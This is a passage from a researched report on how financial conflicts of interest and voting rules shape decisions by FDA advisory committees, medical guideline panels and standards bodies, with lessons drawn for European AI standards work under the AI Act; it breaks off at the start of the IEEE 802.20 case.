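Harm to patients would be a better benchmark. Golec and Cooper describe a study by the political scientist Susan Moffitt of new drugs that reached the FDA between 1986 and 2009. Drugs that went to a committee were less likely to have safety problems after going on sale. Within that group, problems were more likely when members with conflicts of interest took part. This is the only evidence here about outcomes, and it points in the opposite direction from the other evidence. It isn't conclusive either, because the FDA may have needed experts with financial ties most for novel drugs, which are riskier whoever reviews them.

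*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of meetings between 1997 and 2022. Depending on the study, voting members had conflicts at anywhere from 15% to more than 70% of meetings. The evidence linking those conflicts to votes was inconsistent, and some studies found no significant association.

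### The people who speak before the vote

The review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who address the committees. Speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Conflicts among voting members became rarer after the 2007 law, but the review found no such decline among speakers.

A larger study has since covered 161 drug committee meetings from 2015 to 2023. In 43% of the 1,481 testimonies, the speaker disclosed a conflict, usually that a drug company had given money to them or their organisation. The true share could be higher, because the FDA encourages disclosure but does not require it. Travel and lodging made up more than a third of the reported conflicts, according to PharmaVoice. Overall support for approval was 82%, according to *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate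 FDA Drug Advisory*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers did the study. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug than those without.

Money probably explains only part of this enthusiasm. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, 99% supported approval, and many of them had encountered it in a clinical trial. People whom a drug has helped have good reason to travel to a meeting, so a company that pays their fare may only need to choose whom to bring, not change anyone's mind. People who died or gave up on the treatment are unlikely to be there. Public health advocates with no link to a particular disease were the only type of speaker who mostly opposed approval, with 72% of their testimonies against it.

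The researchers did not set out to test whether the speeches change votes. But speakers and committee members are not always clearly distinct groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients or consumers and belong to groups that drug companies fund. In the 2013 data from the Searle Civil Justice Institute, patient representatives with personal conflicts of interest voted for approval 86% of the time, and those without did so 68% of the time. The numbers were small, and the difference was only marginally significant.

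### What carries over to AI

The FDA studies provide almost no direct evidence on company employees, who rarely vote on the drug committees. The industry representative may speak but has no vote, and of the 950 ties Ackerley and colleagues recorded, only six were jobs held by a member or a member's spouse. On JTC 21, however, company employees take part as ordinary experts and help write the text. The closest measured equivalent is Pham-Kanter's exclusive tie to the sponsor, and an employee's tie is normally both exclusive and larger than a consultant's. It seems reasonable to expect employees to lean toward their company at least as strongly, but that is an extrapolation.

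Her finding that ties to several firms do little harm may not apply to AI standards. A vote on a drug concerns one company's product, and the company's rivals often lose if the drug succeeds, whereas a clause in an AI standard applies to every provider. If the committee is deciding whether to require outside testing of hiring software, a consultant with five vendors as clients may have five clients who want the same answer. The consultant's ties would cancel out only on questions that divide the vendors, such as whether the standard should favour a method that one of them has patented. An AI body that copied the distinction between exclusive and multiple ties from drug regulation could therefore admit some of its most conflicted experts.

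Another obstacle is that JTC 21's experts do not vote. To repeat Pham-Kanter's study there, a researcher would need a list of each expert's employer and clients and a record of the position each took on particular clauses. Even then, those positions would show less of the experts' influence than votes do at the FDA. Drug advisers answer a question the agency asks about evidence its own scientists have examined. Standards experts write the text that others vote on, so much of their influence comes before there are any votes or positions to count.

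Publishing individual positions would also have a drawback. Sean Tunis, who worked with the committee that advises Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, recalled that experts would share their doubts about a drug in private but that almost none would do so in public. AJMC reported that the committee eventually replaced its yes-or-no questions with a rating scale so that members could record how strong they thought the evidence was without appearing to make the decision.

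## Do industry ties change what medical guidelines recommend?

A medical guideline sets out how doctors should diagnose and treat a condition. The panels that write them work more like AI standards committees than the FDA's drug advisers do. Drug advisers vote on a question the agency sets about one product. A guideline panel chooses its own questions, weighs the evidence, drafts the text, and usually discusses disagreements until its members can accept the wording.

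A medical guideline affects how a whole field practices, including people who had no part in writing it. The psychiatrist Allen Frances told The Hospitalist (2024) that primary care doctors write 80% of prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, although specialists largely decide the guidance. Most firms that will use EN 18286 are in a similar position, because they sent no one to JTC 21.

Influence is harder to measure on guideline panels than on FDA advisory committees, where researchers could compare how members with and without financial ties voted at the same meeting. A guideline panel issues a single text on behalf of all its members, so researchers have to compare whole guidelines.

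### Comparing documents instead of votes

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies that made this kind of comparison. The studies covered guidelines, reports of drug advisory committees, opinion pieces in medical journals, and narrative reviews, in which an expert summarises the research on a topic. For each type of document, the team calculated a *risk ratio*, which is the share of documents with conflicts of interest that favoured a drug or device, divided by the share of documents without conflicts that did.

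| Type of document | Documents compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | All of the above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If half of the guidelines without conflicts recommend a certain kind of drug, a ratio of 1.26 means that about 63% of the guidelines with conflicts would recommend it. The confidence interval, which is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.93 (about 47%) to 1.69 (about 85%). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, these 86 guidelines are compatible with conflicts having no effect, but they are also compatible with a large effect. There is too little data to tell which is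 right, though people often read such a result as showing no effect.

The interval for each of the four document types includes 1, but the combined interval does not. This can happen because all four estimates are on the same side of 1 and pooling them gives more data. The combined figure is still weak evidence about guidelines, because only 86 of the roughly 1,450 documents were guidelines. The team also decided to pool the four types only after planning the separate analyses.

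Pooling the studies also cannot remove confounding. This was a risk in 15 of the 21 studies because the documents they compared could differ in ways other than conflicts of interest, such as which drugs they covered. For example, an unusually good drug might get favourable guidelines and also make its manufacturer enough money to hire many leading experts. Conflicts of interest would then be associated with favourable recommendations even if the payments had not influenced anyone.

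Specialists draw different conclusions from these numbers. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a version of the same review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*. That version advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on documents whose authors have no financial conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) cites the same interval for guidelines and concludes that the real influence of conflicts remains uncertain. The second conclusion describes the evidence on guidelines more accurately. But even without proof of bias, a doctor choosing between two guidelines can reasonably prefer the one whose authors have fewer financial conflicts.

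### How common ties are, and how often authors declare them

Financial ties are common on guideline panels. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* reviewed 37 studies and found that 45% of 14,764 guideline authors had at least one conflict of interest (cited in Lexchin, 2026, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*). The share ranged from 6% to 100% across studies. In the ten studies that looked for undisclosed industry payments, 32% of authors had received them.

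Researchers can now check guideline authors' declarations of interest against payment records. In the United States, the government's Open Payments database lists almost everything worth more than $10 that drug and device companies give to doctors. In Spain, many companies publish their payments on their own websites. Martín-Benlloch, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, in *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines in Spain* (2026), compared these Spanish records with the declarations in 60 guidelines. Of the 704 guideline authors, 80% appeared in the records for 2016 to 2022, with payments totalling about €13 million.

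Many people wrote for more than one guideline, so the team counted each author's part in each guideline as a separate case, for a total of 810. The declaration was accurate in only 17% of cases, and inaccurate or missing despite earlier payments in 53%. In 271 cases, the guideline carried no declaration for an author who had received money, and in another 74 the author declared less than the records showed. Only 85 cases, about 10% of the total, involved an author who declared no conflicts despite being paid by companies. Some medical societies didn't systematically print declarations, so publishers, rather than dishonest authors, are responsible for much of the problem. The psychiatry guidelines from Spain's Ministry of Health contained no inaccurate declarations among 87 cases, which suggests that a publisher can get authors to disclose if it insists.

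False declarations seem to be more common in the United States. Lexchin reports that 37% of 270 doctors there who wrote guidelines published in 2020 had received payments but declared no conflicts. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) looked only at eye-care guideline authors who had declared nothing, and found that 81 of the 149 had received payments.

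These studies often count any undeclared payment, whether it is a sandwich or a research grant. Small payments may still matter. Lexchin describes a study in which American doctors who had accepted company meals worth $20 or less prescribed the promoted drug more often than its alternatives. But sales staff choose which doctors to feed, and they may prefer those who already like the drug.

Organisations that produce medical guidelines also take industry money. Hospital News' *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in Canadian clinical guidelines on medications* reports that a Canadian team found no guideline in which the producer disclosed its own industry funding. AI standards bodies could have the same gap if they asked experts about their clients but did not publish who sponsors the committee's meetings or staff.

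### The manual that defines mental disorders

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which defines each disorder and so affects who counts as ill. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024), Davis, Diianni and colleagues examined the manual's 2022 revision, DSM-5-TR. Of the 168 people who served on the revision's panels or task force, 92 were American doctors whose payments the team could look up. Companies had paid 55 of them, or 60%, a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019.

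The total is a poor guide to what a typical member received, because individual amounts ranged from just under $14 to $2.7 million. One doctor received nearly a fifth of the money. Research funding made up 71% of the total, and nineteen members shared $1.8 million for services such as giving talks on a company's behalf. Bernard Lo, a medical ethicist quoted by The Hospitalist, thinks such speakers are "basically salespeople" and so should not sit on any guideline panel.

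The association replied that it had required everyone to disclose their income internally. The chairs and the steering committee that reviewed all changes could have no more than $5,000 in industry income, and reviewers took an extra look at text by contributors with worrying disclosures. According to Prescrire's account of the *DSM*, two of the six task force members in the study had industry links, compared with two-thirds of the task force for the previous edition. So the association may have kept the largest conflicts away from the final decisions. But it did not publish any of the disclosures, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers scrutinized the right passages.

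Davis and colleagues did not test whether the payments changed the manual. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the study, said ties were most common on panels for disorders that doctors treat first with drugs. Companies could be paying to influence those panels, or just funding research wherever they have drugs to sell.

### The WHO's opioid guidelines

The World Health Organization (WHO) withdrew two guidance documents after two members of the US Congress alleged that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had influenced their text. The first, issued in 2011, covered national policies for controlled medicines, which include opioids. The second, issued in 2012, covered the treatment of persistent pain in ill children. The members, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, made the allegation in a report published in May 2019.

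The report from the Office of Rep. Katherine Clark (2019) traced WHO's 2011 guidance to a 2000 text by a University of Wisconsin policy group. The group later revealed that it had accepted over $1.6 million from Purdue between 1999 and 2010. Purdue had also funded two international associations that helped WHO with its pain recommendations, according to MassLive's *Rep. Katherine Clark accuses opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma of corrupting World Health* (2019). The Washington Post's *Congressional report* adds that one of them, the International Association for the Study of Pain, allegedly helped pay for the guidelines.

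The other part was about the text of the guidelines. WHO used to recommend a three-step "ladder" of painkillers: drugs like ibuprofen, then weak opioids like codeine, then strong opioids like OxyContin. The guidelines for children dropped the middle step. According to MassLive, the report found that Purdue had long sought this change because it saw the weak opioids as competition. One goal in Purdue's 1996 budget plan was to make OxyContin "the opioid of choice in Step 2". Pain News Network's *WHO Criticized for Withdrawing Opioid Guidelines* quotes another claim that Clark and Rogers objected to, that with opioids "there is no need to fear accidental death or dependence".

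WHO withdrew both documents within a month but gave two different explanations. WHO's *Web statement on pain management guidance*, as published by Clark's office, cited new scientific evidence and said the withdrawal would also deal with any conflicts of interest. The version now on WHO's site, *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019), says WHO acted "out of an abundance of caution" about perceived conflicts that certain experts had declared, and because some of the advice was out of date. Neither statement says whether Purdue had influenced the documents.

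According to TribLive, Purdue said the report was trying to "vilify" it and pointed out that the FDA had approved OxyContin for chronic pain. Palliative care organisations, which work to relieve suffering in serious illness, denied in a *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019) that any company had initiated, funded or influenced the guidelines. They also complained that nobody from the two congressional offices had contacted them. The report had linked one of these organisations, the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care, to Purdue, so it was also defending itself.

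The World Medical Association (WMA, 2019), which represents doctors' organisations, instead protested in a resolution that WHO had withdrawn the documents without publishing its evidence or offering a replacement. Doctors in countries with no rules of their own could no longer point to WHO's advice to justify prescribing opioids, and might face prosecution. WHO has since replaced the 2011 guidance with a new guideline, according to ReliefWeb.

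The evidence shows that Purdue had the opportunity and motive to influence the guidelines, but not that it succeeded. The guidelines for children removed the middle step, as Purdue had long wanted if the report is right. The 1996 budget goal adds little evidence, since it was to win the middle step for OxyContin, not remove it. There was also a medical reason to avoid codeine in children, because their bodies convert it into morphine at very different rates, so the same dose may do nothing for one child and endanger another.

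The safety claim is harder to defend, and in 2019 WHO listed dependence, overdose and accidental death among the risks of opioids. Yet doctors who had watched patients die in pain without morphine could have sincerely overstated its safety. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would still need evidence that Purdue's efforts had plausibly caused part of the change. A public record of who proposed each passage, and why, might have provided that evidence or cleared the authors. It might also have let WHO correct the faulty passages and keep the rest.

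### Influence through scope, thresholds and definitions

Dropping a step from the treatment ladder pointed doctors towards stronger drugs, and nobody had to endorse OxyContin itself. Panels make many such drafting choices, and some change how many people count as ill. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined 16 publications in which American panels had reviewed the definitions of 14 common conditions. Ten publications proposed changes that would widen the definition, one proposed changes that would narrow it, and the effect of the other five was unclear.

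The panels widened definitions in several ways. One created a category called "pre-hypertension" for people whose blood pressure was not yet high enough to count as hypertension. Others lowered the threshold for a diagnosis or adopted a test that detected the condition earlier. Millions more people qualified as having hypertension when experts later lowered the threshold for the upper blood pressure reading from 140 to 130, according to *Redefining disease in the age of blood-based biomarkers* (2025).

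The panels usually had reasons for widening a definition, such as new evidence about future risk, but none rigorously assessed the harm this might do, for instance by leading healthy people to take drugs they didn't need. On average, 75% of a panel's members had industry ties, typically to seven companies each. Three makers of blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 members of the panel that created the category "pre-hypertension". Unlike ties to rival companies in an FDA vote, these ties don't cancel out, because a wider definition brings all three companies more customers.

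Moynihan and colleagues did not show that the ties caused the widening. Almost every panel had members with ties, which left few panels without ties for comparison, and 15 of the 17 members had ties on the one panel that narrowed a definition. Frances, who chaired the task force for an earlier edition of the psychiatric manual, thinks money is the smaller problem. He thinks specialists who have spent their careers on a diagnosis will always want to expand it. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study on this kind of interest. Guidelines with radiologist authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the study covered only 12 guidelines and the confidence interval, 0.92 to 4.77, again included 1.

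The drafters of an AI risk standard face similar choices. The table uses hiring software as an example.

| Choice | In a medical guideline | In an AI risk standard |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to answer | How to detect a disease earlier, but not whether early detection harms healthy people | How a vendor should manage the software's risks, but not when it should refuse to sell it |
| How to define a term | Whether slightly raised blood pressure is a condition | Whether "risk" covers harm to applicants or only threats to the vendor's own objectives |
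| Where to put a threshold | The blood pressure at which a person has hypertension | The gap between men's and women's success rates at which the vendor must act |
| How to measure | Whether one brain scan is enough to diagnose multiple sclerosis | Whether the vendor's own test is enough or an outsider must repeat it |

Drug companies gain when a definition covers more patients, whereas AI providers generally gain when a definition covers fewer systems, harms or incidents. Suppose that 40 of 100 hiring products favour men by more than five percentage points, and ten by more than ten points. If a standard raised its limit from five points to ten, 30 of those products would no longer need fixing, even though the standard would still contain a requirement on discrimination. Companies that sell testing or compliance services, by contrast, gain from broader definitions. Frances's point could also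 apply to AI, since researchers who have spent years studying one danger may want a standard to cover more of it than the evidence supports.

These choices are also easy to miss in a finished draft. A reader who thinks ten points is too lenient can object to the number during the enquiry, but if the drafters left a harm out of the definition of risk, the draft has no clause about it to object to.

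## How do voting rules change what a committee decides?

The same experts can reach different decisions depending on whether they hear each other's votes before casting their own, how much agreement the committee needs, and whether the votes belong to people, companies or countries. The best evidence on the first of these comes from the FDA's advisory committees, because in 2007 the agency changed how they voted, and it published transcripts from before and after the change.

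### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until the end of July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one after another (*sequential voting*), often with a few words of explanation. Since then they have voted all at once (*simultaneous voting*), at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes only after the count. In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the FDA explained that late voters might follow a trend, perhaps without realising it, especially in front of a passionate audience. A comment halfway through a vote could also change how members understood the question, so that the first and last voters were answering different questions.

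Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, counted 38 votes by six drug committees before the change, from January 2005 to July 2007, and found that 17 were unanimous. They doubted that pressure to conform explained most of this agreement. Few votes were closely divided, as one would expect if the experts had mostly read the evidence the same way. In their later count of 202 questions from 2003 to 2010, fewer votes were unanimous after the change, and more had a strong majority with some dissent.

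Urfalino and Costa wrote in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015) that people had underestimated the effect of ending oral voting. Under oral voting, a doubtful member could say yes on condition that only the sickest patients got the drug. Now that member has to press yes or no first and add the condition later, so some qualified yeses may have become noes.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) uses a statistical model of how members vote to separate copying from honest agreement. In the model, each member combines the public evidence with a private judgement based on their own experience, and votes yes if their confidence meets their own standard of proof. Some members, called *herd types*, also take account of the votes they have already heard. Nobody can copy in a simultaneous vote, so those votes show how accurate and how cautious members are when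 they judge alone. The extra agreement in the sequential votes then gives an estimate of copying.

The full study, a chapter of Newham's thesis, *Essays on the Economics of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), covered 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Under sequential voting 48% of results were unanimous, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. The model classed about half of the members as herd types, who are willing to follow earlier voters, but only about 9% of sequential votes, or about one per question on a panel of 11, went against the member's own judgement because of earlier votes. The second figure is lower because herd types usually agree with the earlier voters anyway. Temporary members were more prone to follow than standing members.

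When a member copies, the committee loses that member's own judgement. This seems to be a real loss, since in the model private judgements were right about 80% of the time and simultaneous voting made the committee more likely to reach the correct answer. But the 9% is an estimate from the model, and nobody observed members changing their minds. One former member told Newham that earlier speakers had about a 10% chance of changing his vote, but that he was as likely to move against the trend as with it.

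Much of the fall in unanimity may have come from better discussion. Members who know they won't hear anyone else's vote have more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues think. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* tested this idea on transcripts of 563 FDA meetings about drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016, using software that maps words by meaning to measure how widely each discussion ranged. After the change, discussions covered more varied topics and members shared talking time more equally. They also addressed 9.9% of questions to other voting members by name, up from 8.0%. The broader discussions accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

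The same study followed drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. Six of the 70 drugs from the sequential-voting period later left the market because they were unsafe or didn't work, compared with five of the 145 from the simultaneous-voting period. With only 11 withdrawals, the difference could be due to chance, and the older drugs had also had more time for problems to emerge. Boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind of safety label, fell more sharply, from 14 of 43 drugs to 6 of 68.

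Every committee switched at once, so none still used the old method as a comparison. The law that cut conflict-of-interest waivers came at about the same time, but Newham and Midjord checked and concluded that it did not explain the change in voting.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes from 1997 to 2005 on the FDA panel that reviews heart and circulatory devices. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. This doesn't fit the copying explanation, since copying should have put them in the majority. But the study left out unanimous votes, where copying would be most complete.

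The FDA kept the votes public and dismissed secret ballots in one sentence. Urfalino and Costa drew on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to work out when secrecy would help. An expert who fears losing a company's research contracts could safely vote against it in a secret ballot. An expert who owns the company's shares gains from approval whether or not anyone sees the vote, so secrecy would only hide the bias. Secrecy also fails when a vote is unanimous, because the result reveals how everyone voted.

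### A small lean on an 11-member panel

Suppose 11 members vote on a drug, approval requires at least six yes votes, and each member independently has a 0.52 chance of voting yes. The chance of approval is the sum of the chances of getting exactly six, seven, and so on up to 11 yes votes. Each of these chances is the number of ways to choose that many members, multiplied by 0.52 for every yes and 0.48 for every no. For six yes votes, that is 462 × 0.52⁶ × 0.48⁵, or about 23%. The six chances add up to 55.4%.

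If three members' chance of voting yes rises from 0.52 to 0.63, together they add only a third of a yes vote on average (3 × 0.11), but the chance of approval rises to 63.4%. That increase is roughly what Pham-Kanter found for drug advisers with ties only to the sponsor. Her odds ratio would raise a 0.52 chance to 0.62.

So far nobody has copied anyone. If the three vote first and the others take notice, their lean can count for much more:

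| How the other eight vote | Chance of approval if the first three have no lean | Chance if the first three lean towards yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| They follow the first three if those three agree, and otherwise vote independently | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| They always follow the majority of the first three | 53% | 69% | 16 points |

In the last row, three people decide for all 11. If the leaning members voted last, they would follow the others, and their lean would make no difference. Copying therefore favours whoever speaks first, whether or not they lean towards industry, so a company has a reason to care about the order of speaking as well as the number of seats.

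Copying also makes a committee look surer than it is, which would badly mislead an agency that took an 11 to 0 vote as 11 separate opinions. With the three members leaning, the panel would be unanimous less than 0.2% of the time if all 11 voted independently, but 30% of the time under the rule in the middle row.

The example exaggerates how often a small lean matters. Real committees were unanimous on 29% of questions even when members couldn't copy each other's votes, because they saw the same evidence and it often pointed clearly one way. Three leaning members can change the result only when the others are closely divided. This fits the earlier finding that removing members with financial ties would have changed few FDA committee outcomes.

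### Consensus and staying power

Standards committees try to avoid voting on the text while they write it. ISO and CEN both define *consensus* as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* distinguishes consensus from unanimity, which means nobody votes against. A committee can therefore reach consensus while some members still object.

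In a working group, where experts draft the text, the convenor who runs the meetings decides, with the group's agreement, whether opposition is sustained, whether the issue is substantial and whether the objectors are important. In the full technical committee, the chair decides. The current rulebook, CEN-CENELEC (2026), gives the chair no vote and requires strict impartiality, but judging when a discussion is over may give the chair more influence than a vote would.

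If the full committee cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a majority of its national members. It must then record any sustained opposition from those members or from participating partner organisations, such as groups that represent consumers or small firms. The rule doesn't mention opposition from individual experts.

Suppose 20 experts are drafting the standard for hiring software. Fifteen want outside testing, and the other five, who work for vendors, do not. In a majority vote, the testing clause passes 15 to 5. Under consensus, the five can keep objecting, without persuading anyone, until the convenor, who has a deadline, proposes a compromise that lets vendors do the testing themselves.

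The consensus rule can also protect the public. If 19 of the experts worked for vendors and one represented consumers, the others could outvote her under majority rule, but under consensus she could hold up the text. To do so, she would have to keep attending meetings and responding to new drafts, and the convenor would have to accept that consumers were an important interest. If her organisation couldn't pay for the sixth trip, her opposition would no longer count as sustained, even if she still objected. Consensus lets any minority resist, but resisting takes time and money. A list of members therefore reveals less about a standards committee than about a panel that votes.

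Working-group discussion also resembles the FDA's old method more than its new one, because experts hear one another's positions before they settle their own. The convenor can treat silence as agreement. No study has measured herding in these groups, so the FDA figures are only weak evidence of what might happen in them.

JTC 21's confidentiality rules keep an expert's position from the public but not from other participants, who may include the expert's clients or future employers. An expert who depends on a company therefore lacks both the protection of a secret ballot and the scrutiny of a public vote.

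### Approval thresholds at ISO, CEN and CENELEC

Countries vote when the drafting is done. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook shared by ISO and IEC, the participating members are the national bodies that have committed to working on a particular committee's standards. The first condition in the table applies to their votes, and the second applies to the votes of all national bodies. The European thresholds come from CEN-CENELEC. None of these organisations counts abstentions.

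| Organisation | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | Two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour | No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against |
| CEN | At least 55% of the votes cast are in favour | The countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting |
| CENELEC | More than half of the votes cast are in favour | At least 71% of the votes are in favour after weighting by country |

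A joint committee such as JTC 21 uses the rules of whichever organisation leads on a standard. At ISO, the smallest country's vote counts as much as China's. A company trying to win votes there could therefore concentrate on countries where few other people attend the national committee. CEN's population condition makes that strategy less useful, but small countries' votes still count towards the 55%.

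### ETSI and the 2022 reform

Unlike the other two official European standards bodies, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) lets companies join directly. The size of a company's telecoms business determines its membership fee and its number of votes. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the bodies that represented all the interested groups.

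The EU responded with Regulation 2022/2480. The amendment applied from 9 July 2023 and reserved certain decisions for national standards bodies from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). CEN's *Voting policy* lists these decisions, which include whether to accept a Commission request, start the projects needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. Companies can still do technical work at ETSI, but they no longer have the final say on standards that the Commission has requested. The reform does not cover standards that industry initiates itself.

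National bodies already held the votes at CEN and CENELEC, so the reform there mainly affected members outside the EEA, such as Britain's BSI. For requested standards, including those for the AI Act, both organisations now count the votes twice, once for all members and once for EEA members alone. If only the EEA count succeeds, the standard passes, but members outside the EEA that didn't vote for it don't have to adopt it. If only the full count succeeds, the technical board looks for a compromise. If it can't find one, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

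### One company, several national votes

The companies that lost their votes at ETSI can still sit on mirror committees. Under what CEN calls the *national delegation principle*, interested parties don't vote, but each national body's vote should reflect the balance of their views. This balances interests only within each country. Even if every committee is well balanced, a software company with employees on ten of them can argue its case ten times, while a local trade union or patients' group can argue its case only once. Companies used this route in the fight over Microsoft's OOXML document format at ISO.

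A company that opposes a standard may be able to block it without winning the argument, by keeping a national committee from agreeing. CEN expects a national body to abstain when its interested parties cannot agree, or when nobody in the country has the expertise. Abstentions don't count, so each one gives more weight to the other countries' votes. Germany and France, for instance, have about a third of the EEA's population. If every EEA country voted and only those two were against, a standard would narrowly pass the population condition in the EEA count. If Poland abstained instead of voting yes, because its mirror committee could not agree, the countries in favour would have about 64% of the voting population, and the standard would fail.

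A national body that votes yes at the enquiry is expected to vote yes again at the formal vote, unless the text has changed substantially or an assessor has found that it doesn't fit EU law. If a switch from yes to no would make the standard fail, the committee's secretary contacts the national body to discuss whether it should change its position. The committee can skip the formal vote only if it accepts no technical changes after a successful enquiry. A company that wants to stop or change a standard therefore does best to reach the mirror committees before the enquiry closes.

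National bodies vote by correspondence over several weeks, which could let late voters follow early ones, as on the FDA's old committees. CEN-CENELEC forbids formal discussion of a document at official meetings while the vote is open, and bars members from circulating their positions through official computer systems. Both bans cover only official channels, so a company with people on many mirror committees could still learn privately how other countries intended to vote and pass that on where it would help.

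## How have companies swung votes in technical standards bodies?

Most of what outsiders know about companies swinging votes in standards bodies comes from disputes in which the losing side sued or appealed. Courts and appeal panels then made the participants explain what they had done. Four well-documented disputes concerned electrical wiring, boilers, mobile internet and office documents. The companies exploited different rules in each dispute, and in some they did so without breaking any.

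### Steel makers pack a fire-safety meeting

The National Fire Protection Association is a private American body whose members include companies, unions, insurers, firefighters and officials. It publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments routinely adopt as law. In 1980 the code permitted steel but not plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed allowing plastic too, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. Final approval required only a simple majority of the members who attended the annual meeting, and people who had just joined could vote.

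In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court recounted how Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel firms and their sales agents to fill a standards meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their membership and attendance. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have won if five of the recruits had stayed at home.

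Indian Head appealed to the association's board, lost, and sued under antitrust law. Allied Tube argued that its conduct was like lobbying a legislature, which American antitrust law permits even when the lobbyist wants to hurt a competitor. The Court rejected the comparison because the association was a private body that included competing firms, even though legislatures tended to adopt its code.

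Following the association's rules did not protect Allied Tube either. The Court held that an association "cannot validate the anticompetitive activities of its members" by adopting rules too weak to stop members with a stake in the result from biasing it. According to Judge Lumbard's opinion for the appeals court, a jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million. Antitrust law triples such awards.

The jury also found that Allied Tube had acted partly out of a sincere belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Members of expert bodies often sincerely hold opinions that also serve their commercial interests. The courts could still decide the case without establishing whether the steel makers were right about plastic, because the legal question was how they had won the vote.

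### A boiler company shapes an official answer

A company may not need to win a vote if it can influence how a standards body interprets an existing standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes advisory codes, many of which federal regulations and state laws incorporate. Volunteers from industry and government do much of the work. One volunteer, James, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for part of the boiler code and also a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers.

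A smaller firm, Hydrolevel, won a customer from McDonnell & Miller with a competing device. James and his colleagues at McDonnell & Miller then met the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, and the company wrote to ASME to ask whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's would satisfy the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted an "unofficial response" that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. An ASME employee signed it and sent it on ASME stationery. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

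The subcommittee never voted on this answer, because ASME's procedure let the chairman write it alone. Hydrolevel could not have known that a competitor had planned the question with him. Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but buyers remained wary even after the full committee replied. The company sued only after James's part in drafting the letter became public.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme. Hardin and James had appeared to speak for ASME, and customers believed the answer because of ASME's reputation. The Court also reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

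AI standards will need interpreting too. A company that applies EN 18286, the European standard for quality management under the AI Act, may want to know whether its testing procedure is thorough enough. Whoever answers such questions can loosen or tighten the standard without changing its text, even after the enquiry and formal vote have closed.

### Qualcomm, Intel and the 802.20 wireless group

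The IEEE is an engineers' association whose standards include Wi-Fi. In the early 2000s, its 802.20 working group was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Individuals earned votes in the group by attending meetings, so a company could gain votes by sending more employees or paying consultants to attend. The chip maker Qualcomm wanted the group to adopt its technology. Intel and Motorola had invested in WiMAX, a competing system.

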